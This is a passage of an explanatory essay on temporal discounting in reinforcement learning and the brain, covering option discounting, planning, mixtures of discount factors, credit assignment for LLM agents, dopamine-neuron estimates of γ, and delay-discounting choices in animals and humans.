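Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues (2019) set out to remove this limit in *Per-Decision Option Discounting*. Suppose an agent can reach a reward of 1 in ten steps or a reward of 2 in thirty. At γ = 0.95, the nearer reward is worth 0.60 and the farther one 0.43, so the agent chooses the smaller reward. It would prefer the larger one only if γ were above about 0.966. Turning each trip into an option doesn't change this. The paper proposes a separate discount that applies once per decision. Suppose each trip is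 a single option and the reward comes just after it ends. If the only discount is 0.95 per decision, the two trips are worth 0.95 and 1.90.

This does extend the horizon, though rewards that arrive while an option is still running keep the ordinary discount per step. But the agent loses the reason to hurry that discounting gave the robot in the maze, because a detour of a thousand steps adds no discount to later rewards if it is still one decision. Harutyunyan and colleagues also had a practical motive, since the factor γᵏ varies with the length of the option and removing it can make value estimates less noisy. Removing it also biases the estimates relative to the ordinary discounted values.

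For the sweater, then, 0.56 is the right figure only if the brain discounts by decisions and not by seconds.

### Planning with a model

In model-based planning, a learner imagines what its actions would lead to and evaluates the results. Discounting can still apply, even if the learner can imagine next year as easily as the next minute. The program in the four rooms, for example, was a planner, and it applied γ = 0.9 to every step.

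At γ = 0.5, the monkey's switch, ten steps from the juice, has a learned value of 0.001. If the monkey had a model of the room, it could imagine pressing the switch and follow the consequences to the juice. But if it were trying to maximise discounted reward, it would multiply the value of the juice by 0.5¹⁰ and get 0.001 again. Planning would still help, because the monkey could work out the value of a switch it had never pressed, without waiting for value to spread back over many trials.

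A planner can avoid the discount by using a different objective. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several alternatives, including tasks with a fixed number of steps, tasks that end when the agent reaches a final state, and tasks in which the agent maximises its average reward per step. A planner that adds up undiscounted reward over the next 20 steps gives the switch a value of 1. Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that an agent maximising average reward will accept an arbitrarily long wait for its rewards, provided the long-run average is good. If every goal permanently ends the task, all plans have an average reward of zero, so the objective gives the agent no basis for choosing between them.

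The discount can also be left out by accident. Suppose the planner imagines the moment just before the juice and looks up its learned value. That value is 1, but it is the value of being there now. To maximise discounted reward, the planner must multiply it by γ once for each step it would take to get there. If the planner doesn't do this because nothing in the system tracks the delay, the distant juice counts in full. This happens in the sweater example, where the idea gets its value as soon as it comes to mind.

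I think planning is the most important way around the limit set by a low γ. Training with γ = 0.5 barely lowers the values of situations right next to a reward, and the planner needs only those values, as long as it imagines far enough ahead. For example, if the rewards that an exam certificate leads to are months away, the thought of the certificate would have little learned value under a steep discount, so the planner would have to go on to imagine something close to one of those rewards.

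Errors in the model are the other limit. If each imagined step has a 99 percent chance of being right, a chain of 100 steps has only a 37 percent chance of being right throughout. Klissarov and colleagues note that options help because they cover the same stretch of time in fewer predictions. Five predictions, each with a 99 percent chance of being right, would all be right 95 percent of the time. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) remark in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* that there is no upper limit to the time horizons people can plan for, but they did not test this.

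### Several discount factors at once

A learner could also keep several estimates of value, each with its own γ, and act on their average. Kurth-Nelson and Redish modelled an animal this way, as a group of small TD learners that vote on each action. The group as a whole does not discount exponentially, even though each learner does.

To see why, suppose the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average weight on a reward t steps away is the average of γᵗ over that range:

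∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1/(1 + t)

Averaging γᵗ over learners whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives 1/(1 + t), which is hyperbolic discounting with k = 1. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus et al., 2019) gives the general form, in which averaging γᵏᵗ instead yields 1/(1 + kt). With k = 1, about 0.01 of a reward's value remains at 100 steps. A single learner with the group's average discount factor, 0.5, would have about 8 × 10⁻³¹ left.

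As distance from the reward grows, the values of learners with low discount factors soon become too small to affect the average, which then falls at about the same rate as the values of learners with high discount factors. An example with three learners is enough to show this.

| Delay in steps | γ = 0.6 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | Average of the three | One learner with the mean γ, 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
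| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 7 × 10⁻²³ | 0.00003 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 300 | 3 × 10⁻⁶⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.05 | 0.02 | 5 × 10⁻²⁵ |

After one step, the average and the single learner are indistinguishable. At 100 steps the average is about 15 million times larger, and nearly all of it comes from the learner with γ = 0.99. Anyone who measured this system's discounting only over short delays would therefore badly underestimate how far value reaches. That reach is still limited, because no mixture can extend value further than its member with the highest γ.

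The learners must also keep their values separate. Kurth-Nelson and Redish compared a delay represented as one long state with the same delay divided into ten short ones. When the learners had different discount factors but shared one set of values, discounting over the ten states became exponential, because sharing averages the discount again at every step. In the table, this would replace the fifth column's values with the sixth's. A single learner that applied the hyperbolic formula at each step also discounted exponentially over the ten states. Only learners with separate discount factors and separate values discounted hyperbolically over both the single state and the ten short ones.

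Some evidence from people fits the separate version. In *Discounting of reward sequences*, Zarr, Alexander and Brown (2014) gave 25 participants hypothetical choices between money now and a later series of three $1,000 payments. If separate learners each discount exponentially, the value of a series should be the sum of the values each payment would have alone. In a rival model of hyperbolic discounting, which needs only one learner, payments close together raise each other's value. The additive model generally fitted the choices better, but the data were noisy, and a good fit to choices can't show that the brain contains separate learners. Recordings from dopamine neurons with different discount factors bear on that more directly.

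A mixture of discount factors can also be a sensible response to uncertainty. If γ is the chance that a reward survives each step, a learner that doesn't know that chance should average over the possibilities. Suppose the chance of survival per step is equally likely to be 0.6, 0.9 or 0.99, and stays constant. A reward 100 steps away then has a 12 percent chance of surviving, as in the table.

Fedus and colleagues tested this in a simple simulated world with an unknown risk of dying at each step. The agent chose between paths, and longer paths led to larger rewards. When its assumptions about the risk were right, a mixture of discount factors estimated the paths' values with an average squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single γ they tried. An agent using a single γ of 0.975 still picked the right path, though its value estimates were wrong.

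The case for hyperbolic choice was weaker on Atari games. Fedus and colleagues' hyperbolic agent beat a strong standard program on 14 of 19 games, but an agent that learned the same set of values and acted on those for just one γ did about equally well. The benefit seems to have come from learning about several horizons rather than from acting on their average.

A full hyperbola also brings back the infinite values that discounting was meant to prevent. The weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity, so a steady reward that never ends has infinite value.

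### Credit sent straight to a distant event

A person who gets home to a locked door without their key may remember leaving the house that morning and decide to check for it next time. They connect the mistake directly to the morning, without working back through the hours in between.

Hung and colleagues built this into a learning program called Temporal Value Transport. The agent stores memories as it acts and retrieves them when they help it predict reward. When the agent strongly recalls a moment more than 1/(1−γ) steps in the past, the program multiplies the agent's current value estimate by 0.9 and adds the result to the reward for that moment. Ordinary TD learning then treats the addition as real reward.

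In one of their tasks, the agent could pick up a key in the first room, then spent 30 seconds collecting apples before reaching a door that only the key would open. At 15 steps per second, the apple collecting lasted 450 steps. With γ = 0.96, a value used for some of the agents, discounting over those steps would shrink the reward behind the door to about 10⁻⁸ of its size, while transport keeps 0.9 of it. The agent with transport learned to take the key, but the comparison agents did not do so reliably. The transport agent also handled a 60-second gap in another task.

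Hung and colleagues tried discount factors close to 1, which worked when the apples gave no reward. When the apples gave large and variable rewards, the agents could no longer distinguish the effect of their early actions from the noise. A low γ keeps that noise out, and transport adds back only the distant rewards that memory connects to an event.

Value can travel back in several jumps. In a longer task, the agent needed a key to see a coloured square and later had to pick the matching colour. Value moved from the final choice back to the square, and from there to the key. The discount still applies, but only once per recollection, so two jumps at 0.9 leave 0.81 of the value, however many seconds each jump covers.

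The method has drawbacks. When it makes a false connection, it sends value to an event that had nothing to do with the reward. The agent also did slightly worse on one ordinary task that didn't need long-range credit. It learns slowly, and it has to pick up the key by chance a few times before it has any success to remember.

Work from 2026 applies related ideas to language models that carry out tasks in many steps and get a single reward at the end. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses an older method that measures how much more likely an action becomes once the outcome is known. If an agent takes the key in 20 percent of all attempts but in every attempt that opens the door, the ratio is 5. An action that is equally common in both has a ratio of 1 and gets no extra credit. The ratio doesn't depend on the delay between the action and the outcome. *GraphHCA*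 (2026) shows that when a task has a final goal and every action has a predictable result, an exact formula gives this ratio, and the learner has to estimate only one number for each situation.

One widely used training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), ignores delay in a cruder way. It has the model attempt the same task several times, compares the final rewards, and gives every action in an attempt the same credit, no matter how early it came. GRPO changes how likely the model is to repeat each action without learning values, so there is no value to fade as it spreads backward. However, useless actions in a successful attempt get as much credit as the ones that mattered.

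Attempts to fix this have brought the discount back. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) keeps GRPO's equal credit and adds a second term for each action. This term is the final reward multiplied by γ once for each remaining step and by a weight based on the hindsight ratio. On simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps, a small model trained this way succeeded 96 percent of the time, about 5 points more than with an earlier method that used discounted credit without the hindsight weight.

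Even here, the discount limits how far value reaches less than it appears to. Chakrabarti and Indurthi compare actions that the model took from the same situation, and divide the differences in credit by their spread. If all the actions were equally far from the end, γ shrinks the differences and the spread by the same factor, so it largely cancels out. Otherwise, γ favours the attempts that finished sooner.

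## Discount rates measured in dopamine neurons

If dopamine neurons signal the TD error, it should be possible to estimate γ from their firing. The error at an unexpected cue equals the value the cue adds, and on a simple chain that value shrinks by a factor of γ for each unit of delay before the reward. An experimenter can therefore train an animal on several cues that predict the same reward after different delays, and measure how quickly the response to the cue falls as the delay grows.

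Suppose a neuron fires 10 extra spikes per second at a cue for juice in 1 second, and 5 extra at a cue for the same juice in 3 seconds. The additional 2 seconds of delay halve the response, so the half-life is 2 seconds and γ is 0.5^(1/2), or about 0.71 per second. Differences in how strongly neurons fire don't affect this estimate, because it compares responses within one neuron. Two delays are enough to calculate γ if discounting is exponential, but checking whether it is exponential requires at least three. All discount factors in this section are per second unless marked otherwise.

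Part of a dopamine neuron's response to a cue has little to do with value. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (Schultz, 2010) describes an early component that hardly varies with the delay the cue predicts, followed by a component that does. If an experimenter includes too much of the early component in the measurement, the responses to different delays will differ less than the cues' values do, and the experimenter will overestimate γ.

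### Monkeys waiting up to 16 seconds

Kobayashi and Schultz trained monkeys to associate different cues with the same amount of reward, delivered after delays of 2 to 16 seconds. The dopamine response to the cue fell steadily as the delay grew. It was also lower when the reward was smaller, so a single neuron's response doesn't distinguish a small reward from a late one.

They also measured how much the monkeys valued the delayed rewards, by changing the size of an early reward until the monkey chose the early and late ones equally often. Compared with a reward after 2 seconds, rewards after 4, 8 and 16 seconds had lost about 25, 50 and 75 percent of their value. The value took 6 seconds to halve the first time and 8 seconds to halve again, whereas the two times would be equal under exponential discounting.

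A hyperbola with k = 0.25 per second predicts losses of 25, 50 and 70 percent. An exponential curve through the middle point predicts 21, 50 and 80 percent. Both are close to these rounded figures, but according to the review *Updating dopamine reward signals*, the exponential fitted the monkeys' choices significantly worse than the hyperbola.

The response to the juice itself instead grew with the delay, again more like a hyperbola than an exponential. In the example of the tone, the light and the juice, a fully trained learner has no error left at the juice, however steep the discount. The review offers two possible explanations for the difference. A monkey can't time a 16-second wait exactly, so the moment of delivery may still surprise it. Alternatively, the neurons may compare the full reward with the discounted prediction, whereas the ordinary TD update compares it only with the latest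 estimate, which by then has almost no delay left to discount.

### Fifty neurons in mice

In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) made the same kind of measurement in individual neurons. They trained eight mice on four odours, which were followed by a drop of water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 and 9.375 seconds respectively. A green screen came on 1.25 seconds before each odour to make the odour less startling, so that the response to it would mostly reflect value. They also made the dopamine neurons sensitive to light so they could confirm which cells they were recording.

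The analysis used the firing of 50 neurons between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds after the odour began. The average γ was 0.56, which gives a half-life of 1.2 seconds, and the standard deviation was 0.21. The half-lives one standard deviation below and above the average are 0.7 and 2.7 seconds, so neurons in the same small region of the brain differ widely. For a typical neuron, a reward 9.375 seconds away would have less than half a percent of its full value.

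For single neurons, an exponential curve fitted better than a hyperbolic one. Masset and colleagues think an earlier study found evidence for hyperbolic discounting in single dopamine neurons because it used the response to an uncued reward as its measurement for zero delay. Uncued rewards usually produce large responses, perhaps partly because they are startling.

Surprise could make exponential discounting look hyperbolic. A neuron that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.8 per second, a half-life of 3.1 seconds, should respond to cues for rewards after 2 and 4 seconds with values of 0.64 and 0.41, where 1 is the value of an immediate reward. If surprise raises the response at zero delay from 1 to 1.5, the response seems to fall by 57 percent over the first two seconds and by 36 percent over the next two. The percentage fall shrinks with delay, as it does in hyperbolic discounting.

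The objection is plausible, and refitting the monkey data without the zero-delay point would test it. It doesn't apply to the monkeys' choices, because Kobayashi and Schultz had them choose between a reward after 2 seconds and a later one. Choices can show hyperbolic discounting even if every neuron discounts exponentially, as in Kurth-Nelson and Redish's group of learners.

### The same neurons on a moving track

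A neuron's discount factor could be a property of the neuron or could depend on the task. To find out which, Masset and colleagues used recordings from a second task, in which a mouse watched a virtual corridor move past and received water 7.35 seconds after the movement began. Nothing in this task arrives suddenly, so they estimated γ from the gradual changes in firing before the reward.

The method depends on how fast value grows. Suppose value rises by 25 percent every second as the reward approaches. For a neuron with γ = 0.8, discounting cancels the rise, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, and the error stays at zero. A neuron with a higher γ has a positive error that grows along the track, and one with a lower γ has a negative error that grows larger. The 90 recorded neurons did differ in this way. As the reward approached, firing rose in some neurons, fell in some, and switched between rising and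 falling partway in others, which can happen when value doesn't grow at a constant rate.

Fitting one value curve for all the neurons and a separate γ for each gave an average γ of 0.42, or a half-life of 0.8 seconds. Masset and colleagues recorded 43 of the neurons in both tasks on the same day, and the two estimates of γ had a rank correlation of 0.45. This correlation is moderate, but noise would keep the estimates from correlating perfectly even if each neuron's γ were the same in both tasks. The result suggests that neurons that discount more steeply than others in one task tend to do so in the other, even if their exact γ changes.

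In both tasks, however, Masset and colleagues found no correlation between the discount factors of a mouse's neurons and how steeply the mouse itself discounted, as measured by its licking before the water arrived. Licking in advance takes little effort and is not a choice between rewards, so the lack of a correlation is weak evidence about patience. The mice started licking later when the odour signalled a longer delay, so they had learned about delays long enough for most of the recorded neurons to discount the reward almost to nothing.

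One possible reason is that a group of neurons carries information that no single neuron does. For example, two neurons with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 have half-lives of 1 and 6.6 seconds. A reward of 1 after 2 seconds has a value of 0.25 for the first neuron and 0.81 for the second. A reward of 4 after 4 seconds has values of 0.25 and 2.62. The first neuron responds identically to both rewards, but the ratio between the two neurons' responses depends only on the delay. Masset and colleagues estimated the neurons' discount factors from half of their trials, then used this principle to recover the announced delays from the other half. The method stopped working when they shuffled the neurons' identities.

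If the rest of the brain can do the same, it can recover the size and timing of a reward and weigh them in some other way. The animal could then discount less steeply than its dopamine neurons do. Nobody has shown that the brain uses the signal like this. Even if it does, it could not distinguish a reward from noise if the reward were so distant that even the slowest-discounting neurons hardly responded to it.

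### A discount built into the wiring

In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) looked for where the discount arises. They studied D1 neurons, a type of cell in the striatum that influences dopamine neurons. In one experiment, they repeatedly paired an odour with artificial stimulation of dopamine fibres. The D1 neurons gradually came to respond to the odour but did not respond to the dopamine itself, as expected if their activity represents value.

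A second experiment omitted the training and used light to activate the D1 neurons, in steady trains and in rising or falling ramps. If D1 activity represents value, a steady train represents a constant value V. With no reward, the TD error during the train is γV − V, which is zero when γ is 1 and negative when γ is less than 1.

The dopamine neurons behaved as this formula predicts. They fired a burst when the train began and fell silent or nearly silent when it ended. In between, their firing settled below its normal rate, and stronger stimulation lowered it further. From the responses of single dopamine neurons, Campbell and colleagues calculated a γ of 0.53, which corresponds to a half-life of 1.1 seconds. A model with γ fixed at 1 was worse at predicting recordings it had not been fitted to.

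Campbell and colleagues traced the discount to two opposite effects of D1 activity on dopamine neurons, a quick excitation and a slower inhibition. The inhibition is stronger in total, which pulls γ below 1. If the two were equally strong, they would cancel during a steady train of activity, and γ would be 1. On this account, γ is a physical property of the circuit, and evolution could change it by strengthening one of the two pathways. Campbell and colleagues did not test whether altering the balance changes γ or the animal's patience, and the cells that produce the excitation are still unknown.

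### Why 1.2 seconds in one study and 6.6 in another

The values of 0.53 and 0.56 are close, even though one comes from trained mice smelling odours and the other from artificial stimulation. Both come from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard. Work from a different laboratory suggests much slower discounting.

Sousa (2024) recorded 43 dopamine neurons in six mice, using odours that signalled water after 0, 1.5, 3 or 6 seconds. The work appeared in *Nature* in 2025 as *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*. Campbell and colleagues put the study's discount factor at about 0.9, alongside their own per-second figure. A factor of 0.9 per second gives a half-life of 6.6 seconds. After a 6-second delay, a neuron with γ = 0.9 would retain 53 percent of its response and one with γ = 0.56 would retain 3 percent, a difference that ordinary noise is unlikely to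 produce.

Five of Sousa's neurons had a γ above 1, meaning they responded more to later rewards. Three of the five had no zero-delay cue in their recordings, and when Sousa used a substitute measurement, their estimates no longer differed significantly from 1. Sousa kept all five in the analyses. If 0.9 is the average, these cells can't explain the difference between 0.9 and 0.56, because each would need a γ of about 3.5 for the other 38 to average 0.56.

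The studies also used different time windows. Sousa counted spikes from 0.2 to 0.65 seconds after the odour began, and Masset and colleagues from 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. But the earlier window should include more of the component of the response that doesn't vary with delay, which would make γ too high in Masset and colleagues' study, not in Sousa's.

Neurons might also adapt to the delays they are exposed to. Sousa tested this by dropping one of the odours at the end of a session. The neurons' discount factors fell when he dropped the odour with the longest delay (one-tailed p = 0.04), but did not change significantly when he dropped the one with the shortest. This makes sense if a limited number of neurons has to cover the delays that occur, since distinguishing between later rewards would be useless. But adaptation makes the gap between the two experiments harder to explain. The longest delay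 was 9.375 seconds in Masset and colleagues' experiment and 6 seconds in Sousa's, so adaptation should have given Sousa's neurons the lower γ.

The frequency of rewards may be a better explanation. Sousa found that discount factors were higher in periods when rewards were infrequent, although the evidence for this was weaker. If Sousa's mice generally waited longer between rewards, their neurons would have discounted less steeply. Using both laboratories' cues and delays in the same mice would test this directly.

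| Source of the estimate | γ per second | Half-life | Delay at which 1% is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masset and colleagues, moving track | 0.42 | 0.8 seconds | 5.3 seconds |
| Campbell and colleagues, stimulation | 0.53 | 1.1 seconds | 7.3 seconds |
| Masset and colleagues, odours | 0.56 | 1.2 seconds | 7.9 seconds |
| Sousa, odours | about 0.9 | 6.6 seconds | 44 seconds |

Even the highest of these figures leaves almost nothing of a reward's value after a minute, if value has to travel back second by second. But the figures are averages, and a few neurons that discount slowly could carry value much further back. Such neurons would be hard to measure in experiments like these. A neuron with γ = 0.999, a half-life of nearly 12 minutes, would lose less than 1 percent of its response over the longest delay that Masset and colleagues used, so its γ would be impossible to tell from 1 without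 cues for rewards minutes away.

### Fast and slow regions of the striatum

Dopamine neurons signal to different parts of the striatum, which may work on different timescales. In *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested this in rats with a sensor that glows when dopamine binds to it. Tones signalled that a sugar pellet would probably arrive after 0.6, 3 or 12 seconds. Discounting was steepest in the dorsolateral striatum, which helps control quick movements, and shallowest in the ventral striatum, which supports longer stretches of motivated behaviour. The dorsomedial striatum was in between.

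The order was the same whether Mohebi and colleagues fitted exponential or hyperbolic curves. Their sensor picks up dopamine from many fibres at once, so the measurements can't show which curve describes a single neuron.

In another experiment, three tones signaled a 75, 25 or 0 percent chance of a pellet about three seconds later. By the end of training, dopamine in the dorsomedial striatum rose strongly after the 75 percent tone and dipped after the 0 percent tone. The dorsolateral striatum responded only weakly to all three tones, as would be expected if rewards three seconds away are already heavily discounted there. In the ventral striatum, dopamine responses to the three tones were slow to diverge, and after 15 days dopamine still rose after the 0 percent tone.

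Mohebi and colleagues attribute this slowness to the long horizon. An average trial in this experiment delivered half a pellet, counting some pellets that came without a tone. A learner that counts only the current trial expects 0.75 pellets after the best tone and none after the worst. A learner that also counts the next ten trials in full expects 5.75 and 5. The difference is still 0.75 pellets, but it is now small compared with the total, and random variation in the rewards from the next ten trials obscures it.

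The researchers reproduced the pattern in a simulated network with three sets of values, using time constants of 2, 10 and 1,000 seconds (half-lives of 1.4 seconds, 6.9 seconds and 11.6 minutes). They chose these time constants for the simulation rather than measuring them in rats. With more training, even the slowest part of the network learned to distinguish the cues, so the long horizon only delayed learning.

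Mohebi and colleagues suggest that the regions differ because neural activity changes faster in the dorsolateral striatum. If the brain applied a fixed discount at every change of state, a region with more changes per second would discount more steeply per second. With γ = 0.9 per change, the half-life would be 0.7 seconds at ten changes a second and 6.6 seconds at one change a second.

On this view, thirty seconds with the idea of the sweater in mind might count as only one step of discounting. Masset and colleagues' two tasks offer a hint of support, since neurons discounted more steeply when a corridor was constantly moving past than during a wait after an odour. But the two estimates were calculated differently, and nobody has yet varied the number of state changes while keeping the delay fixed.

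When Campbell and colleagues stimulated D1 neurons in different regions, γ was closer to 1 in the two dorsal regions than in the ventral one. This is the reverse of the gradient Mohebi and colleagues found, though the difference between regions wasn't statistically significant. The two findings may be compatible, because artificial stimulation imposes the same pattern of activity everywhere and so would remove any difference that comes from how fast each region's own activity changes.

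### When rewards come further apart

In all of these experiments, thirsty or hungry animals received many small rewards within an hour or so. If the brain adjusts its timescale to how often rewards come, the half-life of 1.2 seconds may not apply to an animal that eats twice a day.

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, gave mice a short tone followed by sugar water. One group had a minute between trials and another had ten minutes. The one-minute group needed 94 trials on average before they licked in response to the tone, and the ten-minute group needed 8.8. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 and 3.6 trials, respectively. The ten-minute group learned about ten times as much from each trial, so the total training time was about the same for both groups.

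The pattern held for gaps between 30 seconds and 10 minutes. With an hour between trials, mice learned in 3.6 trials, fewer than any other group but more than the 1.3 that exact proportionality would predict. The time between rewards mattered more than the time between tones. When Burke and colleagues kept the tones a minute apart but rewarded only half of them, mice needed 45 rewards, about half as many as before. Giving mice only six trials a day, still a minute apart, did not speed up their learning.

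These results concern the learning rate α, not γ. But the final dopamine response to the tone, which α should not affect, also varied with the gap. Relative to the largest response to the reward, it was 0.31 with one-minute gaps, 0.47 with ten-minute gaps and 0.98 with one-hour gaps. The delay between tone and reward was always 1.25 seconds. If discounting alone caused the difference, the half-life of discounted value would have grown from 0.7 seconds to 1.1 and then to about 43. Other causes are possible, and the experiment can't distinguish them from discounting because it used only one delay.

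Dopamine ramps, which are gradual rises in dopamine as a reward approaches, give more direct evidence about timescales. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) played mice an eight-second tone with a steadily changing pitch and gave them sugar water one second later. Ramps appeared when the gap between trials averaged 8 seconds, but not when it averaged 55 seconds. After a switch to short gaps, ramps appeared on the first day. Within a session, a longer gap tended to weaken the next ramp. In a virtual corridor, ramps again appeared only with short gaps, though the change took longer.

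The change in γ needed to explain this depends on what dopamine represents. If dopamine represents value itself, short gaps must lower γ, because steeper discounting makes value climb more sharply near the reward. If it represents the TD error, as Masset and colleagues assume, short gaps must raise γ, because their model produces upward ramps in neurons that discount little. Sousa's finding goes against the second explanation, because discount factors there were lower when rewards were frequent. A TD account could still work if the value curve also changed with the gap, but how it would change still needs to be explained.

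### A theory that looks backward

Burke et al. and Floeder et al. belong to the same research group, which explains both results with ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), a rival to TD learning. A TD learner predicts at each moment what reward will follow, while an ANCCR learner identifies, after each reward, which cues preceded it more often than chance would explain.

The learner then turns this backward association into a forward prediction with Bayes' rule:

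p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

Suppose a tone comes before 90 percent of rewards, and tones are twice as common as rewards. The chance that a reward follows the tone is then 0.9 × 1/2, or 45 percent. This calculation is valid only if all its terms describe the same stretch of the past. The learner updates the 90 percent figure only when a reward arrives, so if rewards become ten times rarer, each one must have ten times as much weight in the update. This is the proportion that Burke and colleagues found.

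Ordinary TD learning has no such rule. When Burke and colleagues added one to a TD model by hand, the model matched the mice's behaviour more closely, but it still needed more training time when trials were further apart and did not reproduce the final dopamine responses. The dip in dopamine when a reward failed to arrive also emerged long after the response to the cue, at around 107 omissions compared with 25 for the cue response. In a standard TD model, the two should develop together, or the dip should come first.

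ANCCR explains these results better than the TD models that Burke and colleagues tested. It is harder to reconcile with Campbell and colleagues' experiment, in which the circuit turned artificial activity into something very close to a TD error without any learning. The circuit could compute a TD error while another process sets how much the brain learns from it. The brain would then still have a discount factor, but the standard TD update would not fully describe how value spreads.

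### What an adaptive horizon would mean

ANCCR also has a horizon, because each cue leaves a memory trace that fades with time. A cue gets little credit if its trace has faded before the reward arrives. Unlike the eligibility traces of TD learning, these traces determine whether a cue can be linked to the reward.

The trace lasts longer when rewards are further apart. In their simulations, Floeder and colleagues set its time constant to a fifth of the average time between rewards. This gives the trace a half-life of 2.4 seconds when rewards are 17 seconds apart and 8.9 seconds when they are 64 seconds apart. If the same rule held for rewards an hour apart, the half-life would be 8.3 minutes. That is doubtful, because exact proportionality had already failed at an hour in Burke and colleagues' experiment.

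Under this rule, the horizon scales with the interval between rewards. A cue that came one full interval before a reward, at about the time of the previous reward, keeps only e⁻⁵ of its trace, or 0.7 percent. Rarer rewards lengthen the horizon without changing that percentage.

An ordinary TD program with a half-life of 1.2 seconds would have a fixed horizon, but a system that copied the brain's whole learning system might have a horizon that depends on the pattern of rewards. It could look short-sighted in training, with a reward every few seconds, and become more far-sighted in a job where rewards come once an hour. The designer might be able to keep its horizon short with frequent rewards, but only as long as the designer, rather than the system, controlled how often they came.

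## Discounting in the choices of animals and humans

Experimenters test an animal's patience by having it choose between a small reward soon and a larger one later. This choice shows whether the animal will wait, whereas a neuron's response to a cue shows only how delay affects a prediction.

### Finding the point of indifference

We can learn little from a single choice about how steeply an animal discounts delayed rewards. A pigeon that takes two pieces of grain now over six in ten seconds might have waited eight seconds for the six, or might not have waited even one.

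The psychologist James Mazur used an adjusting-delay method to find the delay at which two options are equally attractive. One option gives a small amount of food after a fixed delay. The other gives more food after a delay that the experimenter lengthens when the pigeon chooses it and shortens when the pigeon doesn't. Eventually this delay settles, which means the pigeon no longer prefers either option. In *Delay-amount tradeoffs in choices by pigeons and rats*, Mazur and Biondi adjusted the delay many times a session while pigeons and rats chose between one and two portions of food, one and three, or two and three.

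Mazur's formula for the value of a delayed reward is V = A/(1 + kD), where A is the amount, D the delay and k the steepness of discounting. The value falls to half of A at a delay of 1/k. With k = 0.25 per second, half the value is left at a delay of 4 seconds, a quarter at 12 and an eighth at 28.

According to Sutlief, Walters and colleagues, in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie first tried dividing the amount by the delay, which makes an immediate reward infinitely valuable. Mazur solved this problem by adding 1 to the denominator, though for a long time nobody was sure what the 1 stood for.

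The adjusting-delay method can distinguish Mazur's curve from an exponential one. Suppose a pigeon is indifferent between one portion now and two portions in 4 seconds, and the experimenter then delays the single portion by 10 seconds. Under exponential discounting, only the gap between the rewards matters, so the pigeon should now be indifferent when the double portion comes after 14 seconds. Mazur's hyperbola with k = 0.25 predicts indifference at 24 seconds.

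Vanderveldt, Oliveira and Green review discounting in pigeons, rats and humans in *Delay discounting*. They conclude that a hyperboloid, a slightly more flexible version of Mazur's curve, describes discounting well across species and situations. But in *Ventral striatum supports Methylphenidate therapeutic effects on impulsive choices*, an exponential fitted the choices of three monkeys better in 85 percent of cases, though usually by a small margin.

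### A preference that reverses

Hyperbolic discounting can make an animal switch its preference between two rewards as they get closer. Suppose k is 0.5 per second, and a reward of 4 arrives six seconds after a reward of 2.

| Seconds until the smaller reward | Value of the smaller reward | Value of the larger reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.89 |

Ten seconds ahead, the animal prefers the larger reward. With one second to go, it prefers the smaller one, although only the time has changed. An exponential discounter would never switch, because each passing second raises both values by the same proportion. It would always choose the smaller reward if γ were below about 0.89 per second, and always the larger if γ were higher.

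Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, found such reversals in pigeons. Each trial lasted 60 seconds whatever the bird did, so taking the smaller reward didn't bring the next trial any sooner.

People do something similar with money. In the standard example, given by Rosati, Stevens and colleagues (2007) in *The Evolutionary Origins of Human Patience*, people typically prefer $11 in 31 days to $10 in 30 days, but $10 now to $11 tomorrow. A hyperbola produces the second choice only if k is above 0.1 per day. The average k that Rosati and colleagues measured with a questionnaire was 0.0116 per day, which makes $11 tomorrow worth $10.87 now, well above $10. People discount small sums more steeply than large ones, which may account for part of the mismatch, but one k per person clearly doesn't explain all their choices.

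A system that discounted like this, whether animal or AI, could abandon its own plans simply because time had passed.

### Seconds for monkeys, months for people

In the standard choice task, a reward loses half its value to most animals when it is delayed by a few seconds. Apes wait longer. Rosati and colleagues gave five chimpanzees and five bonobos a choice between two grape halves immediately and six after a delay, and adjusted the delay from one session to the next. On average, the bonobos were indifferent between the two options at a delay of 74 seconds and the chimpanzees at 123 seconds.

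At those delays, value falls to a third, since two pieces now are worth as much as six later. On Mazur's curve, value halves at half that delay. The table uses this conversion for the apes and calculates the other figures from each experiment's k. The rat data come from *Impulsive Choices Emerge When the Anterior Cingulate Cortex Fails*, and the data for the first group of monkeys come from *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task* (Blanchard and Hayden, 2015).

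| Who chose | Delay at which value halves |
|---|---|
| Four monkeys (Blanchard and Hayden) | 1.3 to 2.6 seconds |
| Three monkeys (*Ventral striatum supports Methylphenidate therapeutic effects on impulsive choices*) | 3.2 to 6.3 seconds |
| Rats (*Impulsive Choices Emerge When the Anterior Cingulate Cortex Fails*) | 12 seconds |
| Bonobos (Rosati and colleagues) | 37 seconds |
| Chimpanzees (Rosati and colleagues) | 61 seconds |
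| Humans, questionnaire about money (Rosati and colleagues) | 86 days |

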